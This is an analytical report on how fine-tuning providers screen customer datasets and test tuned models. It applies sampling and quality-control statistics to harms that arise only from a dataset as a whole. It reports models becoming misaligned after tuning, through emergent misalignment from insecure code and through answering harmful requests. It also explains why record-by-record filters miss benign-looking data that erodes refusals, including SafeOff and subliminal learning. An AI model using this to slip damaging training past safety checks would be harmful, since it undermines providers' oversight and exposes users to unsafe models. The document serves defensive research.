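# Statistical screening of customer fine-tuning jobs when no single training example looks harmful

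## Customer fine-tuning and the checks providers run now

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a fairly small set of examples to make it behave in a particular way, such as answering in a company's house style or sorting complaints into that company's own categories. Several AI firms and cloud providers sell this as a service. The customer supplies the examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets a private version of the provider's model.

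Customer fine-tuning carries a risk for the provider, because training that teaches a model a customer's tone can also weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Some providers therefore inspect the customer's training data and test the resulting model. Inspection works well enough on a file full of threats and weapon recipes, but much less well when every example is innocuous and training still makes the model less safe. An aggregate harm is a loss of safety caused by the dataset as a whole, although no single example breaks the rules.

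Manufacturers have worked for a century on the related problem of judging a large quantity of goods from a limited number of tests. Their methods are called statistical quality control. How much these methods can help a fine-tuning provider depends first on what information the provider has.

### What a fine-tuning job consists of

In a fine-tuning job, a customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains its model on it to produce a tuned model. The provider's model before the job is called the base model. Each entry in the dataset is a record, usually a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give.

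OpenAI shows developers how fine-tuning works with a file of ten records. Each pairs a question about the weather in an American city with the correct request to a weather-lookup tool. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model, in this case the small GPT-4.1 nano, and starts the job. During training, the provider adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the answers in the records more likely. The sample job makes ten passes through the records and takes about fifteen minutes, according to its time stamps. The customer then receives a name for the tuned model and can use it to send prompts, as with any other model.

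OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 records and suggests starting with 50 good ones. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* suggests at least 100 to 500, while Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* recommends hundreds or thousands and allows files of up to 512 megabytes. A reviewer can quickly read 50 records, but a 512-megabyte file is too large for anyone to read in full.

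OpenAI and Microsoft both let a customer start a fine-tuning job from an already tuned model, so the model the customer finally deploys may have been tuned on several datasets. One job can also produce more than one model. The provider saves a checkpoint, a complete working copy of the model, at the end of each pass through the data, and both companies keep the last three available. An inspector therefore has to decide which copy to test and what to compare it with.

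A provider holds the whole dataset and can measure the base model's behaviour before the job starts. It can then run as many test prompts on the tuned model as its budget allows. Once the customer's application is running, the provider can in principle monitor prompts and answers, within the limits of its privacy commitments. It does not know why the customer put these records together, and it cannot know in advance what the tuned model's users will ask.

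### Refusals, benchmarks and judges

A model trained only to continue text from the internet will answer almost anything. Developers then train it further to decline harmful requests, a step called refusal training. Google's guidance on safety tuning describes the usual training data as queries likely to produce an answer that breaks the developer's content policies, each paired with a safe response.

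Refusal training data has the same format as a customer's dataset, with prompts paired with the answers to learn. Both kinds of training change the same weights by the same kind of procedure. Customer fine-tuning comes last and could undo the refusal training, since nothing in the format prevents this.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes content filters as a barrier that blocks harmful output without directly influencing the model's behavior. Fine-tuning doesn't change such a filter, because the filter is separate from the model's weights. But it has to catch each harmful answer as it appears, and a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests produces more harmful answers.

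A safety benchmark, in its simplest form, is a fixed list of harmful requests used to test whether a model still refuses them. The tester gives the model every request and measures its harmful-answer rate, which is the share of requests it answers instead of refusing. Because the list is fixed, the tester can compare the base model's rate with the tuned model's.

With thousands of answers per model to check, another language model, called the judge, generally decides which ones count as harmful. Microsoft does this in a service that tests customers' AI applications. One GPT-4o model, tuned for the purpose, generates hostile test conversations, and a second GPT-4o model labels the content risk in the results as very low, low, medium or high. Judges are inexpensive and quick, but they make mistakes, so a measured harmful-answer rate reflects both the tuned model's behaviour and the judge's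 errors.

### The checks OpenAI and Microsoft document

OpenAI inspects each job twice, starting with a screen of the uploaded file. The most direct evidence of how this screen works is a rejection notice that a customer copied into a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*. OpenAI's stated grounds were that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or else that it tries to create outputs that would violate them. The first ground suggests a record-by-record check, meaning any filter that judges each training example on its own, followed by a count of the examples that fail. The second could mean that OpenAI also considers what the file as a whole would teach the model, but the notice doesn't describe a method, and the wording may be no more than a catch-all.

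If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model and then tests the result in 13 categories. The categories include hate, threatening harassment, violence, propaganda, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, instructions for self-harm, help with crimes and the handling of sensitive data. OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category beforehand and blocks the tuned model from deployment if too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail. This rule closely resembles a factory's acceptance plan. The customer receives a message identifying the failed categories and can retrieve the details, which OpenAI suggests using to decide what training data to add before another attempt.

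Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's and other models through its Foundry platform, and it also runs checks before and after training. The fullest account is in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training, Microsoft scans the dataset for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any content exceeds a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a list of the harm types involved. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a query on Microsoft's support forum, a customer (Ayala, 2025) quoted a notice that read "violence (70)" and referred to line numbers, so the 70 is presumably a count of flagged lines.

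After training, Microsoft tests the tuned model in simulated conversations, as it does its large base models, and looks for harmful output in the same four areas. If the rate of such output is above what Microsoft considers acceptable, it does not make the model available for deployment. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and their own content-filter settings do not affect them. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either check.

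That account dates from a time when GPT-4o headed the list of tunable models. The second check is evidently still in use, because according to Microsoft's May 2026 guide, the company runs safety evaluations before a customer can deploy a checkpoint from a paused job. It is less clear whether Microsoft runs the same test on the open models on its current list, since the older account covers only OpenAI's models.

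Microsoft runs the evaluations in private workspaces, does not store training data in connection with them, and logs only whether the model is deployable. This suits customers with confidential data, but the log does not show whether a model passed comfortably or barely, or whether successive jobs are getting closer to the threshold for failing.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict these tests are, because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives the number of test prompts or the cut-off for any category, and no other provider appears to have published such figures. The number of prompts matters as well as the cut-off. Suppose two providers both say they block models with "too many failures", but one blocks at 2 failures in 20 prompts and the other at 100 in 1,000. Both cut-offs are ten per cent, but chance affects the first test's result far more, so a model that deserved to fail would pass it far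 more often.

Providers have good reasons to keep some details of the test secret, chiefly that a customer who knows the exact test can train a model to pass it. The case for hiding the sample size is weaker than the case for hiding the prompts. Publishing the sample size would reveal little about the prompts' content and would let outsiders estimate how much protection the test can offer.

Screening the training file does almost nothing to detect aggregate harm. Every record in such a dataset passes a record-by-record check by definition, so the violation count stays at zero however long the file is. Unless OpenAI's second ground for rejection reflects a substantial check, detection depends on testing the tuned model.

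### Who offers the service in December 2026

OpenAI's inspection system, the better documented of the two, will soon have no jobs left to inspect. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and in April 2024 it reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. That is at least several hundred models a day, so the checks had to be automatic from early on.

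OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it did the same for those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting jobs from the remaining customers. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes one of these in the final days will be able to use it for little more than a week.

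Microsoft is supporting the same models for longer. In a company blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) said that hundreds of customers were using tuned versions of those two models and promised them more time. Under Microsoft's schedule as of June 2026, existing customers can keep training the GPT-4.1 family until at least 14 April 2027 and can run the tuned models until October 2027. New customers could start only until the base models retired, which Microsoft had planned for October 2026, so they probably can't start now.

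In May 2026 Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available on Foundry, though with gated access. In this method an automatic grader scores the model's answers and the model learns to raise its scores, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate written answers. If the training file contains no model answers, a record-by-record check has less to read, and an inspector would also want to examine the grader. Foundry's May list of tunable models also includes four with open weights, which anyone may download: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

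Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers fine-tuning on its Bedrock platform. Training usually takes three or four hours but can take up to 24, according to AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes safeguards on the use of models. Automated systems look for violations in the traffic, and AWS keeps flagged traffic to certain models for up to 30 days. It can suspend a customer who breaks the terms or does not respond to its questions. The document does not mention training data, so it does not show whether Bedrock screens it.

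Google Cloud lets customers tune its Gemini models, and its guide uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as the example. Customers can request an automatic evaluation when the job finishes, but they choose what it measures, and the metric in Google Cloud's sample code is fluency. The evaluation is for the customer's own use, whereas OpenAI uses its 13 categories to decide whether a tuned model may go into service.

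Some newer services give customers much more control over training. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sells access to a training interface called Tinker. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers bring their own data and training loop, including the rewards, and the company runs the infrastructure. The cloud host Together AI has a similar offer for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. According to its *Together Post-Training*, the customer writes the loop and owns the resulting model. Under these arrangements, the provider may never have a finished file to inspect before training begins. The examples may arrive bit by bit as the customer's program runs, and the program can choose the next batch based on the last one.

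Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* covers the company's own weights and modified versions of them. It lists many forbidden uses and makes the user responsible for compliance. It does not mention screening datasets or testing tuned models, though Tinker also has separate service terms. A policy of this kind gives the company grounds to act against a customer after misuse, but does not itself detect the misuse.

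These checks apply only when customers fine-tune through a provider. Anyone with suitable hardware can download open weights and fine-tune them privately, and then no provider screens the training file, tests the model or sees the traffic. The best open models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Screening therefore mainly protects models whose weights stay on the provider's machines, along with any open models that customers tune on a hosted service for convenience.

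### The vocabulary of quality control

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the American telephone manufacturer Western Electric, drew up the first control chart in 1924 to tell when a production line had changed by more than chance would explain. Within a few years, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig at the affiliated Bell Telephone Laboratories were working out how many items an inspector needs to sample from a batch before accepting or rejecting it. These sampling plans became common during the Second World War.

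A lot is the batch of items an inspector accepts or rejects as a unit, such as a crate of ten thousand fuses. A failing item is a fuse that does not meet the specification. The inspector tests only a sample, because testing a fuse destroys it or testing them all would cost too much, and accepts or rejects the crate based on how many fail.

In a fine-tuning job, either the dataset or the tuned model could be treated as the lot. The dataset's items are its records, and sampling is hardly needed there because a provider can run an automatic filter over every record. The tuned model's items are its answers to individual test prompts. No provider can try every prompt that a user might type, so any test of the model covers only a sample. Nobody can list all the possible prompts either, so the tester can't draw from them at random as the fuse inspector can from the crate. The tester has to choose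 or write the prompts, and the result depends on how well they cover the ways the model might misbehave.

The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable jobs that the provider rejects, and the miss rate is the share of unacceptable jobs that it accepts. For a given number of test prompts, a stricter cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. Using more prompts can lower both rates, provided that the prompts probe the right behaviour and the judge labels the answers correctly. Both rates also depend on what counts as an unacceptable model, which is a policy decision that a sampling plan can't settle.

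Dodge and Romig's plans apply to one lot at a time, while Shewhart's charts track successive lots from the same line to detect changes in the process. In an invented example, a provider blocks any tuned model that fails more than 5 of its test prompts. For months, one customer's models fail 0 or 1, and then six in a row fail 4 each. Each of the six passes when checked alone, but an inspector who compares them with the earlier counts can see that something about this customer's jobs has changed.

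## How harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's safety

Research since 2023 has found four ways that a fine-tuning dataset can make a model less safe while a content filter finds little or nothing wrong with the data. Ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Harmless records can train the model not to refuse. Data with one narrow flaw, such as computer code with security holes, can lead to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. And a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which is called subliminal learning.

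In each of these cases, an inspector needs to know whether the individual records are really clean, because a better filter would help only if they are not. Insecure code, for example, is not clean, so a filter that could analyse code might reject it.

### Ordinary data that wears down refusals

The early evidence came from tuning models on two collections of everyday requests and answers, Stanford's Alpaca and software company Databricks' Dolly, which developers use to make models better at following instructions. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on them, with one pass through the data. They gave the tuned models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Their harmfulness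 rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent after fine-tuning on Dolly. Llama-2's rate started below 1 per cent and reached 16.1 per cent after Alpaca and 12.1 per cent after Dolly. Safety consistently declined more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, so an average over all categories can hide a large loss in one.

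Newer models show the same effect. In tests from April, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned three open models on Dolly for *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They scored the answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, a classifier with a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific, usable harmful answer). After tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.300, Qwen2.5-14B 0.204 and Qwen2.5-32B 0.224. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the untuned models scored 0.026, 0.088 and 0.095 on harmful requests in English. These are probably the right scores to compare against. If so, Llama's score rose more than tenfold and the two Qwen scores somewhat more than doubled.

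The damage ordinary data does depends heavily on the training method. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, while LoRA uses fewer computing resources by leaving them unchanged and training a small set of added weights. The researchers made five training passes through 100 or 5,000 Alpaca records, then measured the model's harmful-answer rate and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

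| Training method | Alpaca records | Harmful-answer rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA | 100 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA | 5,000 | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca records gives the most alarming figure, and 100 Dolly records also raised the rate, to 66.9 per cent. But the MMLU score fell by nearly 14 points in the Alpaca run, so a customer would probably notice that the model had become worse in general and start again.

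The LoRA run with 5,000 records should worry a provider more. That model kept most of its general knowledge but answered almost half of the harmful requests, so a customer who checked only its usefulness would have no reason to suspect a problem. The base model also matters, since Qwen2.5-7B answered only 9.1 per cent of the harmful requests after the same LoRA training. Guo and colleagues tested only mid-sized open models and leave open whether the largest ones are as fragile.

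Some earlier researchers had blamed most of the damage on a few unusual records. If they were right, an inspector could find and delete those records. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two published rankings to pick the 100 Alpaca records that should conflict least with safety training. Choosing these records reduced the damage but fell far short of preventing it. After full fine-tuning on them, Llama-3.1-8B still answered 52.7 or 66.7 per cent of the harmful requests, depending on the ranking, compared with 76.2 per cent for 100 random records.

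The records in these datasets are all clean or nearly all clean. Qi and colleagues' versions contain no safety-related questions. In *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the content filter Llama Guard flagged 0.6 per cent of the records in a tidied version of Alpaca.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than openly harmful data did. But when Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 GSM8K records, the model refused about 97 per cent of harmful requests. An inspector can't judge how dangerous a dataset is from the data alone, because the danger also depends on the model and the training settings.

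A provider may be able to prevent much of this damage. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, and the harmful-answer rate fell below that of the base model. The same datasets raised the rate substantially on two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI built safeguards into the service, but from outside they could not tell whether it changes the training or intervenes when the tuned model answers.

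### Training a model on its own answers

Fine-tuning might weaken refusals simply by disturbing the weights, whatever the data contains. Fraser and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, had the model write its own answers, and trained it on those. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds.

The harmful-answer rate was much lower than after training on the datasets' original answers. With the Dolly questions, one training pass left the model safer than it was at the start, and further passes left it slightly less safe. Both versions used the same questions and training procedure, so those can't explain the difference. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from the newness of the content.

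That conclusion is a little stronger than the experiment supports. A model already gives high probability to the kind of answer it writes itself, so training on such answers probably changes the weights less. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of what the new answers contain from the effect of how much they change the weights. It also covers only one very small model, and Fraser and colleagues give the results only as a graph. Under either explanation, though, the damage depends on how a record differs from what the base model would have written, and a filter that examines only the record cannot measure that difference.

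The damage also seems to be shallow. Guo and colleagues tuned a Llama model on 100 Alpaca records and found that its internal signals for refusing were still present, but those for complying had become stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9 per cent of the lost preference for refusing. Further training on just ten examples of refusals brought the harmful-answer rate back to zero. After training on 5,000 ordinary records, 50 such examples were enough.

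### Harmless requests that the model would have refused

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because the wording resembles something dangerous. A pharmacy whose assistant will not discuss safe doses has good reason to fix this, and the obvious fix is to train the model on such requests with proper answers. Wang and colleagues reported in October 2026 that this training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

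Their explanation is that the model learns to switch from refusing to answering. Each record in their dataset, SafeOff, pairs an ordinary, harmless answer with a harmless request that the base model has some tendency to refuse. Training might teach the model to answer only requests like these, which would do no harm. But it might instead teach the model to refuse less in general, so that it also answers harmful requests, a behavior that openly harmful training data teaches directly.

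Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested them on three benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A judge scored the answers from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help. On AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.01 before any tuning, 1.13 after tuning on ordinary Alpaca data, 2.82 after SafeOff and 4.64 after openly harmful data. On every benchmark, SafeOff weakened each model's safety more than any other dataset without openly harmful content did. Qwen3-4B was affected least, averaging 2.08 on AdvBench.

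Llama Guard flagged 0.0 per cent of the SafeOff records, but it examined only those left after Wang and colleagues had used a different filter to discard about 8.7 per cent of the candidates. This shows that a damaging dataset can pass a filter completely, but not that filters would find nothing in the original candidates. Qi and colleagues found something similar in 2023, when ten records that no moderation tool had flagged raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0 to 87.3 per cent.

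The measured size of the problem depends on what the tester counts. Besides the judge's scores, Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate, the share of answers that contain no stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, this rate reached 0.94. The average harm score was 2.82, so many of those answers were vague or not very harmful. The model had not simply broken down, because it refused 3.5 per cent of a set of harmless requests, compared with 3.0 per cent before tuning.

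To see how the damage grows with the amount of SafeOff data, Wang and colleagues built training sets of 1,000 records that mixed SafeOff and ordinary data in different proportions. They used these sets to train Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the three models.

| Share of SafeOff records | Mean harm (1 to 5) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.42 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.15 |
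| 0.7 | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.27 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 2.47 | 0.94 |

Attack success rose from 0.11 to 0.94, with most of the increase occurring at shares above 0.7. A model tuned only on ordinary data scored 0.04. The extra damage at a share of one half is therefore modest, and a test with few prompts could easily miss it.

The share alone is a poor guide, though. In another set of runs, Wang and colleagues kept all 1,000 SafeOff records and added up to 2,000 harmless ones, either dialogue summaries or GSM8K maths problems. Attack success was at least 0.79 in seven of the eight mixtures and 0.56 in the other, which had 2,000 maths problems. Mean harm fell more clearly, from 2.47 to between 1.53 and 2.43.

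In the most diluted mixtures, SafeOff made up only a third of the data, yet attack success was 0.56 or 0.96, compared with 0.15 in the table for a share of 0.3. The diluted mixtures contained more than three times as many SafeOff records, and the added data differed in kind from the SafeOff records. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters. Attack success also rose as Wang and colleagues added more dialogue summaries. Dilution would not be expected to cause this, and it may just be variation between training runs. In any case, it would be unsafe to accept a file because its share of suspicious records is below some percentage.

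Wang and colleagues have not established that learning to switch from refusing to answering causes the loss of safety. As a control, they trained a model to refuse the same requests. If their explanation is right, this model should stay safe. It did, but only because it could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One version refused every harmless request, and a version trained on more varied refusals still refused two-thirds of them. Wang and colleagues call the control unresolved. Their explanation does fit the other results, and it suggests that a whole dataset could be given a screening score based on how often the base model refuses its prompts.

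### Flawed data and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tuned models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. The tuned models wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that tuning on secure code did not produce it.

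A competent programmer or a security scanner could find the security holes in these records by checking them one at a time. The file gets past a provider only if the provider is screening for other problems. A badly protected database, for instance, falls outside the four harm areas that Microsoft scans for. The same is true of other datasets that produce the effect, such as the bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports sets that Orgad and colleagues used. A doctor could reject the medical answers individually, but a filter for hateful or violent language probably would not.

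The flaw in the code is only part of the cause of the broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues also trained on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the misbehaviour then largely disappeared, although the text was nearly identical. A stricter filter that rejected every file with vulnerable code would therefore block both the harmful dataset and the harmless one, which a company that trains security staff might want to use.

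Emergent misalignment also makes the tuned model harder to test, because it is different from a loss of refusals. Orgad and colleagues measured it with eight open-ended questions. A judge rated each answer, and they counted an answer only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. A benchmark of only harmful requests could miss this behaviour. Orgad and colleagues also found evidence that the two problems have separate causes inside the model. Disabling a small set of weights that harmful answers depend on did not reduce emergent misalignment, but disabling a different set did.

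Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is, but there is fairly direct evidence of a cause, at least in the models tested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* argues that the untuned model already contains a pattern of internal activity, a kind of persona, that goes with misbehaviour. Blocking this pattern during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to an untuned model produced rates of up to 45.4 per cent.

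Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. The internal changes that others had taken as its signature did not consistently accompany the misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), which treats the cause as an open question, reports that misalignment rates can also shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. It proposes measuring the change from base model to tuned model across eight kinds of misbehaviour and pairing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. A provider can easily make the comparison with the base model, but it rarely has a matched harmless version of a customer's dataset.

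### Traits carried by unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter gives one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then responds to unrelated requests, such as to continue a sequence of numbers. The experimenter fine-tunes a second model, the student, on these requests and responses, then asks it about animals. Sometimes the student's answers also show a love of cats.

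The individual records here contain nothing that a filter for harmful content would flag. One sequence in the literature begins 845, 778, 982. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA. If this is right, a provider could influence it through the choice of training method, although LoRA is also the method that did less damage to refusals in Guo and colleagues' tests.

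The effect generally requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises experiments in which the trait passed to the student mainly through a few tokens, the word pieces that models read and write. These tokens occur at the rare points where teachers with different traits would have continued differently, and hiding them from the student mostly stopped the transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a single direction in the teacher's internal activity carried the trait, and removing that direction while the teacher generated the data eliminated nearly all of the effect. Both findings depend on access to the teacher, so they give an inspector little to search for in an uploaded file.

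On a hosted service, a customer can meet the shared base model condition without trying, because having the provider's own model write the training examples is cheap and convenient. Fraser and colleagues found that a model's own answers did little damage, but the untuned model wrote the answers in their experiment. If a customer uses an earlier tuned model that has developed a fault, its answers might pass the fault on.

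How often this would weaken refusals is unclear. Many of the experiments use harmless preferences, for owls or cats, and even there it can be hard to tell whether the student has acquired the preference or only a tendency to mention the animal. Wang and colleagues ran a small test in which a model with less strict safety training supplied the answers to ordinary requests. Mean harm on AdvBench was 1.24, compared with 1.04 for the ordinary answers, and attack success hardly changed. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the two models shared a base, so the test may have missed the condition under which traits pass most easily.

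A better content filter would not help when the training data is a list of numbers. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) showed that checking records one at a time is limited in principle, because records that are each benign can together teach a model to give harmful information.

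## Inspecting the training data, by record and as a whole

### Sampling records

A provider that wants a person to check an uploaded file can save money by having them read a random sample of the records. The right sample size depends on how rare the bad records might be. Suppose that a share p of the records is bad, meaning that a careful reader would reject them. One random record is acceptable with probability 1 − p. If the file is much larger than the sample, n random records are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the reader's chance of finding at least one bad record is

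1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records are bad, a reader who looks at 100 has a 63 per cent chance of finding one. A 95 per cent chance takes 299 records, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Dividing 3 by the share of bad records gives nearly the same answer and works for other small shares, so a share of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 records. In quality engineering, the acceptance plan (n, c) means testing n items and accepting the lot if at most c fail. Reading 299 records and rejecting the file if any is bad is the plan (299, 0).

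The size of the file has little effect on how many records to sample unless the sample is a large part of the file. In a file of 1,000 records with ten bad ones, a random sample of 258 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad record.

Sampling is worthwhile only if examining each record takes a lot of time or computation. If a person spent two minutes on each record (an invented figure), 299 records would take about ten hours. A content filter is fast enough to run on every record, and so are some much heavier computations. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) calculated how each of 939,343 records would change the weights of a small model. This took 61 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors.

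### Files with no bad records

In a file that causes aggregate harm, no record breaks the rules. The share p is therefore 0, and the formula gives a detection chance of 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 for every sample size, so the usual fix of drawing a larger sample doesn't help. A plan that tolerates a few failures also accepts the file, as does a reviewer who reads every record.

Real filters flag some records in harmless files, which can make a sampling plan reject the file. In the SafeOff experiments, Llama Guard flagged 5.0 per cent of one comparison dataset and 0.0 per cent of SafeOff. The plan (299, 3) using Llama Guard would reject the comparison dataset almost every time, because a sample of 299 should contain about 15 flagged records, and it would accept SafeOff. Yet Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was as safe after training on the comparison dataset as before, with a mean harm score of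 1.00 on AdvBench, whereas training on SafeOff made it much less safe.

A provider could redefine a bad record as one that, when used for training, makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. But the size of that effect varies, and many ordinary records probably have it to a small degree, so the provider would need to measure the effect of each record instead of simply labeling it good or bad.

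### Averaging a score over the file

A fuse inspector can count how many fuses fail to blow at the rated current, or record the current at which each fuse blows and average the readings. The second method, called sampling by variables, usually needs fewer items for the same error rates. It can also reveal that a production line is drifting while every fuse still passes.

Content filters can also be used to rank records, because many calculate a probability before they give a label. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked the Dolly records by Llama Guard's probability that they were unsafe, then trained Llama-3-8B on the top 1,000. The tuned model answered 82.5 per cent of the harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark, compared with 37.0 per cent after training on 1,000 random records. The filter might have flagged some of the top records anyway. The ranking was also poor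 at identifying safe records, since training on the 1,000 with the lowest probabilities produced a rate of 66.75 per cent, again worse than training on random ones.

The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of σ among the records of ordinary files, and every record in a damaging file scores 0.1σ higher than it otherwise would. Nobody could see this in a single record. If an inspector drew one record from each kind of file, and the scores followed a bell curve, the record from the damaging file would have the higher score only 53 per cent of the time. But the average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. Measured in that unit, the shift is

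z = 0.1σ ÷ (σ/√n) = 0.1√n

For 1,000 records, z is 3.2. Chance alone would push an ordinary file's average that high about once in 1,300 files.

The records may not be independent, because customers often produce them from templates. Suppose 1,000 records come from 50 templates, 20 from each, and the scores of records from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The file then carries about as much information as 95 independent records, and z falls to just under 1.

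### Differences between honest customers

There is a more serious problem with this calculation. It compares the file's average with the average for honest customers, meaning those with an ordinary business purpose, as if they all had the same one. A law firm's contracts and a tutoring company's algebra problems will score differently on almost any measure. If τ is the standard deviation of the true averages across honest customers, the average of one honest file has a standard deviation of

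√(τ² + σ²/n)

More records reduce only the second term. The table gives illustrative values of z for the same shift of 0.1σ, first with no differences between honest customers and then with τ = 0.2σ.

| Records in the file | z if honest customers all have the same average | z if their averages have a spread of 0.2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.50 |
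| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 0.50 |

When the spread is included, the shift never exceeds half a standard deviation, however large the file is. If the provider sets its cut-off to reject 5 per cent of honest files, it will reject only about 13 per cent of damaging files. Rejecting 95 per cent of damaging files with the same cut-off would require a shift of about 0.66σ in every record.

A spread of 0.2σ is probably not too pessimistic. Reddy and colleagues scored the records of Tulu 3, a large public training collection, and removed the 20 per cent whose effect on the weights most resembled that of unsafe answers. This cut 7.9, 17.2 and 19.4 per cent of the records from three collections of maths problems within Tulu 3. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, those shares imply that the three collections' average scores have a spread of about 0.3σ. All three contain maths, so customers in different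 industries may well differ by more.

The provider can reduce the spread by choosing a better comparison. It could compare a law firm's data with data from other law firms or from the same firm's earlier jobs. It could also have the base model answer the customer's prompts, then score how much the customer's answers differ from the model's. This removes much of the influence of subject matter, and it is consistent with the finding that a model's own answers do little damage as training data.

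### How often the base model refuses the prompts

The simplest score ignores the customer's answers. Before the job, the provider sends the training prompts to the base model and counts how many it refuses. A random sample of 200 prompts is enough to estimate the refusal rate to within about 7 percentage points. The reason to try this score is Wang and colleagues' explanation of SafeOff, that training a model to answer prompts it would have refused may make it less inclined to refuse in general.

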